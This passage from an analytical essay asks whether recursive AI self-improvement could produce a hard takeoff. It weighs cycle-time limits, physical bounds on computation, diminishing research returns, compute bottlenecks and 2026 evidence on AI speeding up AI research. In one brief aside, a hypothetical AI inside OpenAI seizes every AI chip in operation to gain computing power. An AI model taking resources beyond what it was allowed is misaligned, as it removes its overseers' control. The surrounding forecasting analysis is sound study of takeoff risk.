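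Ord calls the condition on cycle times the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopha whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. Cycles that shrink towards zero do not necessarily meet it. If the nth cycle takes 1/n years, the first thousand take 7.5 years, the first million take 14.4, and the total grows without limit. Cycles of 1/n² years do meet the condition, because all of them together take less than 20 months.

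Even huge gains per cycle do not make growth singular if the cycles shrink too slowly. Ord gives an example in which the nth cycle takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a 620-digit number within 25 months, but the growth is not singular. Growth is singular if the nth cycle instead takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, yet A then takes about 63 years to reach 100 and another 37 to become infinite. For anyone worried about a fast takeoff, the non-singular growth is far more concerning.

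Any minimum cycle time rules out singular growth. If no cycle can take less than a day, at most 365 can happen in a year, and finitely many finite gains cannot add up to infinity. This holds whether the minimum comes from the speed of light, training runs or experiments.

One might object that cycles overlap, since developers can start on the next model before they finish the last. Ord also considers a continuous version with a fixed delay, which answers this objection:

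dA/dt = f(A one delay ago)

If an improvement takes a month to help produce the next one, progress in June depends only on AI's capability in May. That capability was finite, so June's progress is finite too, and the same holds for every later month. Overlapping projects can smooth progress, but they cannot remove the delay. The relevant delay, though, is that of the fastest loop that keeps producing improvements, which could be far shorter than a training run.

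Ord published the paper on 28 August 2026, so critics have had little time to respond. The proof is hard to dispute. A more promising criticism is that it rules out something almost nobody expected.

### Solomonoff's example with a one-month floor

Ord illustrates singular growth with a simplified version of Solomonoff's model. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers run on those computers, so they now work twice as fast and achieve the next doubling in one year. The one after that takes half a year, and so on:

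2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

This series does not appear in Solomonoff's essay, which uses the equations described above. Yudkowsky once used a similar example with a doubling time of eighteen months. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), he explained that he meant it to illustrate feedback and not as a plausible scenario, partly because nothing justifies assuming that the doublings continue forever. The example also works only if AI does the research. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky guesses that much faster computers would barely help Intel's human engineers, perhaps shortening the doubling time from eighteen months to seventeen.

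Now suppose that no cycle can take less than a month. The first five cycles take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so the limit does not affect them. The sixth would take about three weeks without the limit, so it and every later cycle take a month instead.

| Time since the start | Speed without a floor | Speed with a one-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3 years, 6 months | 8 | 8 |
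| 3 years, 9 months | 16 | 16 |
| 3 years, 10.5 months | 32 | 32 |
| 4 years | infinite | 64 |
| 4 years, 10.5 months | – | 131,072 |

With the floor, growth eventually becomes exponential, with speed doubling every month and so rising 4,096-fold per year. That increase is finite, but its 12 doublings would have taken 24 years at the original pace.

Ord thinks a real explosion could follow a similar path. At first humans do the research, and capability grows exponentially at its usual rate. As AI takes over more of the work, the cycles get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the cycles cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

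The floor can come too late to make much difference. Suppose the first cycle takes a year, each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, and every cycle doubles A. Without a floor, A would become infinite after ten years. A one-month floor takes effect only after 24 cycles and 9.2 years, by which time A has grown about 17 millionfold.

The exponential phase also assumes that each cycle multiplies capability by the same factor. If each cycle instead added the same amount, a fixed cycle time would produce linear growth. Ord judges constant multiplication quite plausible, but his theorem gives no reason to expect it.

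### How fast growth can be with a fixed cycle time

Gains might also increase from cycle to cycle. Suppose every cycle takes exactly one month and adds A² to capability. Starting from 2, the first month adds 4, the second adds 36, and so on:

2 → 6 → 42 → 1,806 → 3,263,442

Capability has grown more than 1.6 millionfold in four months, although every cycle still takes one month. The delay does slow growth at first. In the continuous model with the same growth rate, A would become infinite after half a month, before the first cycle had ended. But shorter cycles would speed up growth. A would pass three million in 36 days if a cycle took nine days, as in the rough estimate for a lab with OpenAI's chips, and in four days if a cycle took one day.

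A shortest cycle time therefore rules out a mathematical singularity but not a hard takeoff. To rule out a hard takeoff, a critic also needs a limit on the gain per cycle. If each cycle multiplies A by g, then

shortest time for an F-fold increase = shortest cycle × log F / log g

rounded up to a whole number of cycles. With nine-day cycles, a thousandfold increase takes 90 days if each cycle doubles A, 27 days if each multiplies it by ten, and nine days if one cycle is enough. The case with doubling is too slow to count as a hard takeoff. The tenfold case would qualify, if a thousandfold increase in A amounts to going far beyond human level.

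These examples also show why Ord wants to track cycle times separately from doubling times. In the example with gains of A², the average doubling time falls from 19 days in the first month to 11, then 6, then 3. There cannot be a singularity, because the cycle time is still one month, but an observer might conclude that one was days away because the doubling times look much like Solomonoff's series. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after is also faster than exponential, but it need not lead to a singularity. If the pattern continued, A would be about 310 times as large after a year and would remain finite at every later date.

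Measurements over a limited period cannot show whether growth will become singular, because that depends on the curve's whole future, and progress may speed up or slow down later. Tiny differences also have enormous effects near the boundary between singular and non-singular growth, and tests of AI capability are rough. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their cycle times, especially for initial training and reinforcement learning.

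He does not find his theorem reassuring. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, which he considers dangerous enough. According to the summary of an interview he gave Robert Wiblin in July 2026, he thinks self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but the theorem does not establish this.

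### What A measures

All these models treat capability as a number, but there is no agreed scale for intelligence. Even chess has more than one natural scale. Progress in chess programs looks roughly linear in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. But each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so the same progress looks exponential when measured in odds.

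Ord shows that the choice between such scales does not affect whether growth is singular. If A passes every finite level by a certain date, so does its logarithm, and vice versa. The choice does affect whether growth is faster than exponential. In the example with gains of A², the base-10 logarithm of A goes from 0.3 to 0.8, 1.6, 3.3 and 6.5, roughly doubling every month, which is exponential growth.

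This makes it very difficult to predict a hard takeoff from these curves. A system that scores 3,263,442 might be vastly more capable than one that scores 2, or only several times better at things that matter. The theorem holds on either scale, but it concerns infinity. How long AI takes to get far past human level depends on how scores translate into real abilities, which the equations don't specify.

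Some measures could become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If mistakes occur at random, a system that averages 100 hours between them completes 99% of one-hour tasks without error. If the average became infinite, that share would rise only to 100%. A single cycle could make the average infinite by removing the last source of error, and a minimum cycle time would not prevent this. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that every gain is finite.

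Ord compares this to an early description of a black hole's edge, which contained an infinity that physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates. He warns of a similar weakness in the time horizon, the research organisation METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer work that METR tests, but it might still be poor at learning from experience or at creative work.

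Many economic models measure AI progress by computational efficiency. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, and Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would let present methods succeed on tasks without such a check. If he is right, efficiency could rise enormously while an AI system remained worse than humans at some important kinds of work.

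## How far away the limits of energy and computation are

A ceiling on capability could prevent a hard takeoff only if it were just above human level. The best-understood physical ceiling is on how much computation a machine can do with a given amount of energy.

### Landauer's limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer gives off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit:

least energy per erased bit = k_B × T × ln 2

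Here T is the temperature in kelvin and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature (300 kelvin) the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

*Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains why erasing a bit produces heat. The basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so when a computer resets a bit to 0, the information about its old value ends up in the random motion of the surrounding molecules, which is heat. Many logical operations lose no information and so need not produce this heat, although John von Neumann had guessed that all of them do. NOT, for example, turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the input can be worked out from the output. AND does lose information, because three different pairs of inputs give the output 0.

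According to *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021), an experiment confirmed the limit in 2012. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for designing low-energy circuits, puts the energy of one switching operation in ordinary chips at about a million times the limit.

Landauer's formula limits how many bits a computer can erase per joule, but it has no time term, so a computer with twice the power supply can erase twice as many bits per second.

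### Reversible computing

A computer that never erased anything could avoid Landauer's limit. Charles Bennett proved in 1973 that any computation can run on reversible steps alone. One such step, the Toffoli gate, takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the first two, neither of which is erased.

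The drawback is that intermediate results pile up. To clear them without erasing information, the computer copies its final answer and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns all the other bits to their starting values.

Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, count the moves a reversible computer needs when each step depends on the one before. If the computer has room to save its state after every step, a calculation of 1,024 steps takes 2,047 moves, about twice as many as usual. A method of Bennett's that repeatedly clears and recomputes saved states needs room for only 11 states but takes 59,049 moves.

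Each reversible move also has to be slow, because the energy it loses is roughly proportional to 1/τ, where τ is the time it takes. To cut the loss to a tenth, a computer has to run at a tenth of the speed. Avoiding erasure takes more operations, so when time is short, erasing can use less energy. Suppose a reversible move uses one unit of energy and an erasure uses eight. For four steps of a long calculation, a computer that erases every old state needs eight operations and 36 units. With room for four saved states, the best schedule erases only one state every four steps, and needs ten operations and 17 units.

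Thumann and Soloveichik note that designers can compensate for slow steps by adding parallel hardware, but Amdahl's law limits how much this helps. Reversible computing could therefore raise the limit on total computation while making a single chain of thought slower. For an AI system improving within days, the lost speed would matter more than the additional computation.

The technology is also immature. Engineers have built circuits that recover part of the energy of each switch, but *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* (Loss, 2026) reports that these circuits still move energy thousands of times k_B T at each point in the circuit. Loss proposes computing with the spins of single electrons instead. He calculates that a gate at 4 kelvin would use about 100 times Landauer's minimum for that temperature, and that a better version could go below the minimum. The calculation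 does not show whether anyone can build a large computer this way.

### The ultimate bounds

Physics also limits computers that waste no energy. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Seth Lloyd applied this limit to one kilogram of matter, counting all its mass as energy, and got 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. That is more than 10^35 times the speed of a high-end graphics processor.

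Jacob Bekenstein's bound sets a similar limit on memory. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

Nobody knows how to build such machines. Lloyd writes that the memory of his one-kilogram computer would look like a thermonuclear explosion. To remove its errors, the computer would have to take in and give off about as much power as the Sun. He adds that engineers may never reach these limits, however ingenious they become.

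### Forethought's estimates

In a February 2025 note, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill of Forethought tried to estimate more realistic ceilings. They measured progress in "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for how well the software uses it.

| Source of progress | Room for improvement, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Better software | about 13 (range 9 to 17) |
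| Better chip technology | about 6 |
| More energy for chips, on Earth | about 5 |
| More energy for chips, in the rest of the solar system | about 9 more |

The software estimate starts from the brain. The note puts a human lifetime of learning at 10^24 FLOP and assumes that an AI model two generations after GPT-4 would take 10^29 FLOP to train. If each of the model's operations is as useful as one of the brain's, the model learns 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, so matching the brain would gain five orders of magnitude. The note adds 4 to 12 more for learning better than the brain does, because people spend little of their lives studying, often from poor material, and because evolution designed the brain by blind search, under biological constraints that software does not have.

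For chips, the note uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit result erases at least eight bits, which the note rounds up to ten. At ten erasures per operation, a joule could power about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, compared with about 10^13 today, a gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude. The note adopts an Epoch AI estimate that the present kind of chip can achieve only about two of those orders of magnitude.

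The energy figures come from multiplying rough estimates. AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and by one estimate this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these increases would give AI chips about 300,000 times as much energy as they use now. Capturing all of the Sun's output would multiply that by another billion.

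The authors call this a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods. The estimate for software beyond the brain is the weakest part. In a discussion of Forethought's paper on the speed and size of a software explosion, one of its authors called a similar part of that paper's estimate "especially ungrounded". It came from asking various people for their guesses and having others review the results. The author also agreed that the true uncertainty was much larger than the paper's simulations allowed for.

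The first five orders of magnitude are also uncertain, because they depend on the guess that human-level AI will need 10^29 FLOP. If the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used for Grok 4 were enough, AI would be less than three orders of magnitude behind the brain.

Most of the improvement shown as possible in the table would also be unavailable during a hard takeoff, because the chips and their power supply would stay nearly the same. The remaining source of improvement is software, whose limit is the hardest to estimate.

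### Is the brain close to the limit?

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that the efficiency of the human brain indicates how much hardware can still improve. If the brain is a million times less efficient than it could be, an AI system that matched it could still improve its hardware about a millionfold. He equates this to perhaps two decades of ordinary progress in chips, which an intelligence explosion could compress into much less time. If the brain is already near the practical limits, building human-level AI will use up most of the available gains, and takeoff will be slower.

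In a passage that Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Yudkowsky estimates that the brain computes roughly half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature allows. He attributes this to the thousands of ions that each stretch of nerve fibre has to pump in and out before it can fire again.

Cannell replies that the bare Landauer limit is the wrong standard, because it applies only to bits that switch infinitely slowly or come out wrong half the time. Heat can knock a bit into the wrong state, and a bit with more energy E resists this better:

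error probability = e^(−E / k_B T)

At room temperature, a bit with 0.1 electronvolts of energy is wrong about 2% of the time. With one electronvolt, it is wrong less than once in 10^16, but that energy is 56 times Landauer's minimum.

Precision takes even more energy. Cannell treats a synapse as a device that multiplies graded signals, represented by the number of ions that cross a membrane. Random noise makes small numbers of ions unreliable, and each extra bit of precision takes about four times as many. Eight bits take about 100,000 ions, so on his account the synapse needs the ions that Yudkowsky considers wasted. At 0.1 electronvolts per ion, all the brain's synapses need between 0.1 and 1 watt in total. Cannell estimates that signals along the brain's wiring need about as much again. The brain uses about 10 watts, so he concludes that it is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit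 for a conventional computer of its size. A much smaller brain could be a few orders of magnitude more efficient because its wires would be shorter, but it would be very hard to cool.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as waste. With 10^14 synaptic operations per second and 10 watts, the brain does about 10^13 operations per joule. That is also Forethought's figure for today's chips, so by Forethought's method the brain is about 6.5 orders of magnitude below the ceiling, close to Yudkowsky's number. But Cannell's minimum energy for one multiplication is more than 50,000 times the energy of the ten erasures that Forethought allows, which accounts for most of the gap.

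Cannell's minimum assumes eight-bit precision. At four bits, a synapse would need only about 1/256 as many ions, and he acknowledges that many synapses are less precise than eight bits. He also excludes reversible computing as impractical for the near future. Still, his standard seems more useful for the chips that people know how to build. He estimates that graphics processors are one or two orders of magnitude from their practical limits, which is consistent with the estimate of two orders of magnitude that Forethought took from Epoch AI.

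### From efficient brains to a slow takeoff

Cannell's conclusion about takeoff is harder to defend than his physics. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* praises his analysis and offers money for a check of its technical claims, but calls it "up for debate" whether the conclusions about takeoff follow from it.

One objection is that an AI system does not have to fit inside a skull or run on the energy in food. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* suggested that a superintelligence could build a factory-sized brain. At 10 watts each, a one-gigawatt power station could run a hundred million brains. Another commenter recalled a comparison with birds, which may fly more efficiently than jet planes but are slower and carry no passengers. This commenter also noted that Cannell himself does not expect energy to be a tight constraint on early human-level AI.

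Energy does not rule out fast thinking either. Cannell argues that the brain is slow to save energy. An equally efficient artificial brain would use 10 watts at a thousand cycles per second, 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion. He points out that at a billion cycles per second, a brain-sized machine would be hotter than the surface of the Sun. But engineers could spread the machine out and cool it, though this would require longer wires. If this did not reduce its efficiency, the same power station could run a hundred minds, each thinking a million times faster than a human.

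A software takeoff would not need better hardware. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* doubted Cannell's model for this reason, and thought a takeoff would begin with algorithms as capable as the brain's rather than hardware as efficient as the brain. The essay explicitly excludes software efficiency. Cannell separately doubts that software gains will be large, but those doubts concern how brains and neural networks learn, and no calculation about heat or wiring supports them.

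An efficient brain can even be evidence that software has a lot of room to improve, since the first five orders of magnitude of improvement in Forethought's estimate come from how little computation a person needs to learn. Cannell avoids this implication by predicting that human-level AI will need about as much training computation as GPT-4, but that prediction looks doubtful after Grok 4. The brain may not be the limit either. Open Philanthropy, which has published estimates of the brain's computing power, points out that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's.

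### What a distant ceiling says about speed

Forethought's estimate of 13 orders of magnitude for software efficiency gains amounts to about 43 doublings. Reaching that ceiling would take 43 years if efficiency doubled every year, or about six weeks if it doubled every day. The distance to the ceiling is the same in both cases, so we can't infer from it which pace is more likely.

A ceiling could still slow progress well before anyone reached it. Suppose growth slows steadily as the remaining orders of magnitude run out, so that its rate has halved when half of them are gone. A thousandfold improvement would then take 14% longer than it would with no ceiling if the ceiling were 13 orders of magnitude away, and 85% longer if it were four orders of magnitude away. Even a fairly low ceiling would therefore not turn a takeoff of days into one of years. Research may get harder much sooner for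 reasons other than the physical limit, as Forethought warns.

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, use Landauer's limit and limits on power and bandwidth to derive conditions under which AI capability cannot become infinite in a finite time. They distinguish growth to infinity from growth that is very fast but bounded. Like Ord's minimum cycle time, these conditions rule out growth to infinity in a finite time but do not rule out a hard takeoff.

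Delays would constrain training speed long before Landauer's limit did. At 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, a one-gigawatt data centre could do all the arithmetic in Grok 4's training run in 17 milliseconds, but with today's delays the run would still take at least an hour and a half.

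## Other arguments against a hard takeoff

Many critics of a hard takeoff don't rely on latency. Some argue that improvements get harder to find, others that AI researchers would run short of computing power for experiments, and others that AI has so far done too little to speed up its own development. A minimum cycle time rules out a hard takeoff only if there is also a limit on the gain per cycle, and arguments like these could supply one.

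### Ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish go first, and the rest are harder to catch. Drug companies won more than forty approvals per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, and less than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers doubled the capacity of their hardware about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but each unit of research effort achieved only an eighteenth as much by the end, so they had to spend far more on research.

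Thorstad expects AI researchers to face the same decline, because it comes from the problem rather than from whoever is working on it. He grants that AI would cope better with one cause of the decline, the growing amount a researcher has to know, and that diminishing returns might not prevent a modest advance. But he thinks even a small decline would add up over many cycles.

The chip figures cover forty-three years, or about 21 doublings, so an eighteenfold decline in research productivity means that each doubling took roughly 15% more research than the one before. After ten doublings, the next takes about four times as much. If AI systems did the research and their number grew in proportion to computing power, they would by then supply a thousand times as much labour. In Jones's formula, these figures give a β of about 0.2 if λ is 1, and growth stops being faster than exponential only when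 β reaches λ. Thorstad's example therefore shows that ideas get harder to find, but not that they get harder fast enough to prevent an explosion.

Each advance may do less to speed up the next in AI research than in chip design. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Davidson's estimate of five software doublings for each doubling of the pace also implies much weaker feedback than the chip figures do.

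### When difficulty rises with intelligence

Benthall makes a similar point in *Don't Fear the Reaper* by changing Bostrom's ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance. If a system's effort grows with its intelligence I and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall lets recalcitrance grow with intelligence too:

rate of change in intelligence = (a + b × I) / (c + d × I)

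As I increases, this rate approaches b/d, so growth becomes linear. For example, if the rate is I/(1 + I), it is 0.5 when I is 1 and 0.9 when I is 9, and it never exceeds 1.

To see whether recalcitrance would increase, Benthall considers prediction, which is part of most intelligent activity. A system could predict better by improving the accuracy of its calculations, their speed, its prior assumptions or its data. It cannot be more accurate than a perfect calculation or faster than its hardware allows. Benthall argues that it also cannot improve its prior intelligently, because the prior is what it believes before it has learned anything. That leaves data, which it has to collect from the world.

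The first two limits are ceilings and may be very distant. The third holds for an idealised Bayesian reasoner, but a neural network's design works much like a prior, and developers can compare designs by training each on the same data. Data are the most promising limit of the four, although AI can produce its own data where a computer can check the answers, as in chess or formal mathematics. When the data must come from laboratories or people, physical delay strengthens Benthall's argument, because the system must wait for a response however fast it computes.

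Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, tried to quantify the difficulty of designing more intelligent minds in two 2014 posts, which Gwern quotes at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam pointed out that computational chemistry was still hard, although a dollar bought trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, because the work grows much faster than the size of the molecule. He calculated that if designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. If the team's ability is 1, the AI can do 2 units of work, which is enough to design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.41, roughly 70% of 2.

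By the same rule, however, the human team, with an ability of 1, could not have built an AI with an ability of 2. Gwern's simpler objection is that the AI could copy itself to get a successor 100% as intelligent.

Naam's second post starts from the assumption that a mind of intelligence 1 can build one of intelligence 2. If difficulty still grows with the square, a mind of intelligence I can then build one of intelligence 2√I:

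1 → 2 → 2.83 → 3.36 → 3.67 → …

The sequence levels off at 4. From calculations like this, Naam concluded that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway.

But the sequence levels off only because each mind designs its successor from scratch, with the same time and computing power as the last one. If each mind could build on the existing design, it would have to do only the additional work. The work per extra unit of intelligence would then grow in proportion to I, and so would the mind's ability to do it, which gives Benthall's linear growth. More computing power would also change the result. With nine times as much, roughly what a system inside OpenAI could gain by seizing every AI chip in operation, the sequence would level off at 36.

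Gwern's main reply is that complexity theory usually describes the cost of exact solutions in the worst case, which practical systems rarely need. For the travelling salesman problem, researchers have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, so two systems that face the same rise in difficulty can differ greatly in speed.

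Small advantages can have large effects, too. Gwern calculates from Elo ratings that Komodo, the best chess program of 2016, would win about 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, but 99.8% of five-game matches. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and although each additional neuron presumably helped less than the one before, only humans have been to the moon.

This is a convincing answer to the claim that complexity will keep AI weak, but it is less convincing about speed. Gwern accepts that each gain in intelligence may take more computation than the last and replies that an AI could acquire more. In a takeoff lasting days, however, the AI would have to manage with nearly the same chips. Gwern also points out that an intelligence explosion doesn't have to continue forever to be dangerous. Naam's model doesn't specify how much capability a unit of intelligence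 represents, so we can't use it to judge whether a mind that levels off at 4 would be dangerous.

Yudkowsky also regards the returns on reinvested intelligence as the key issue, and latency does not affect how hard the next idea is to find. But delay and diminishing returns together slow a takeoff much more than either does alone. If every nine-day cycle doubles capability, a thousandfold gain takes 90 days. If returns have fallen to 10% per cycle, the same gain takes 73 cycles, or nearly 22 months. If a cycle took one minute, 73 cycles would take little more than an hour.

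### Too few chips for experiments

Thorstad also argues, by the same reasoning as Amdahl's law, that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. In AI research, the bottleneck could be running experiments. A million AI researchers could propose many experiments, but during a takeoff they would have hardly more chips to run them on than human researchers had before them.

Economists often describe such a situation with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

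Y = [a × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is research output, K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour and *a* is the weight of computing power. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. With equal weights and an elasticity of one half, the formula simplifies to

Y = 2KL / (K + L)

If K and L both start at 1, Y also starts at 1. Ten times as much labour raises output to 1.82, a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98, and no amount raises it above 2. Amdahl's law gives the same figures for the speedup of a job that is half sequential.

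The result depends heavily on the elasticity. The table shows research output with equal weights and a fixed amount of computing power. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

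Published estimates for AI research disagree even on whether the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is above or below 1. The elasticity is hard to measure because AI companies have tended to expand their staff and their computing power together. No company has had a hundred times as many researchers with the same stock of chips, which is the case that matters here. The effect of adding labour also depends on the weight of each input. With an elasticity of one half and a weight of a quarter on computing power, unlimited labour would quadruple output.

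The best reply is that better algorithms let a fixed number of chips do more. If an algorithm lets a lab train an equally good test model with a tenth of the computation, the lab can run ten times as many experiments. With unlimited labour and an elasticity of one half, output is 2K, so it would also rise tenfold. This works only if small experiments remain informative. If researchers can learn what they need only from models as large as the best ones, and those keep growing, better algorithms will not relieve the shortage.

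AI researchers could also waste less computing power by choosing experiments more carefully and stopping failed ones early. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's coding agents succeed without human help at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but at only 35% of those that involve launching them.

A shortage of chips would limit research even if signals travelled instantly, so this argument does not depend on latency. Delay strengthens the argument when experiments have to run one after another.

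### How much of the research AI does

If AI were about to improve itself explosively, one might expect it to be speeding up AI research noticeably already. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam estimates that the feedback from AI into AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, and he warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

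Part of Naam's evidence is an OpenAI report on its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. Naam reads the report as showing that, over the first seven months of 2026, the models reached 80% success only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes. On METR's benchmark, by contrast, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had an 80% success rate on three-hour coding tasks. Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ, but concludes that real research is at least ten times harder than one would expect from benchmarks.

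An AI with a high success rate on single tasks can still be unreliable over a whole project. If it succeeds at each task 86% of the time and nobody corrects its failures, it will get ten tasks in a row right only 22% of the time.

Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind this figure. Naam points out that, in Anthropic's graph, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the tasks but completes none of them autonomously.

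Newer figures from OpenAI, also self-reported, suggest that the 15-minute estimate is out of date. Between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents are much worse at some kinds of work, such as writing code for running models, where they succeeded at only 25% of tasks. OpenAI still describes humans as a core part of the research.

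### How much faster people work

AI can do a large share of the work without speeding it up much. In an experiment in early 2025, METR found that open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the first experiment now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. The true gain could be much larger, because the follow-up missed some of the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI.

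Self-reported gains are bigger. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

An even larger figure comes from Anthropic, whose developers, according to The Decoder, produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before coding agents. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR (2026) converted the figure into a productivity gain using economists' production functions, with code and other work as the two inputs. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs is 1, eight times as much code makes them √8 = 2.83 times as productive. If AI mainly speeds up less important code, they become 2.33 to 2.66 times as productive. The conversion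 assumes that the new code is as useful as the old, but AI may simply write longer programs.

Anthropic's employees have given even higher estimates. In March, the median estimate among 130 employees was a fourfold gain. By October, users of the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers the October figure very weak evidence because employees answered informal polls with little thought, and because individual gains do not translate directly into faster progress for a company.

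OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its headcount. If computing power and labour have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of one half, those losses would cut output by 18% and 25% respectively. This would mean the agents raise output by between a fifth and a third. The conversion is crude, the questions were hypothetical, and the researchers may have assumed they could fall back on older agents. Even so, the result suggests a much smaller gain than the polls at Anthropic do.

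### Whether progress has accelerated

The pace of progress is better evidence than hours saved. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. However, Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, so it could have happened without AI helping with the research.

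METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to separate the two. Over 11 weeks, METR researchers examined internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmarks, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

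METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, mainly by assisting human researchers. In September, Anthropic had reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its progress. An estimate based only on released models was 1.7 times, and adding newer, unreleased models raised it to 1.9 times.

This is the best evidence that AI is already accelerating its own development, but outsiders cannot check most of it. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research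 but said it was hard to tell by how much. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

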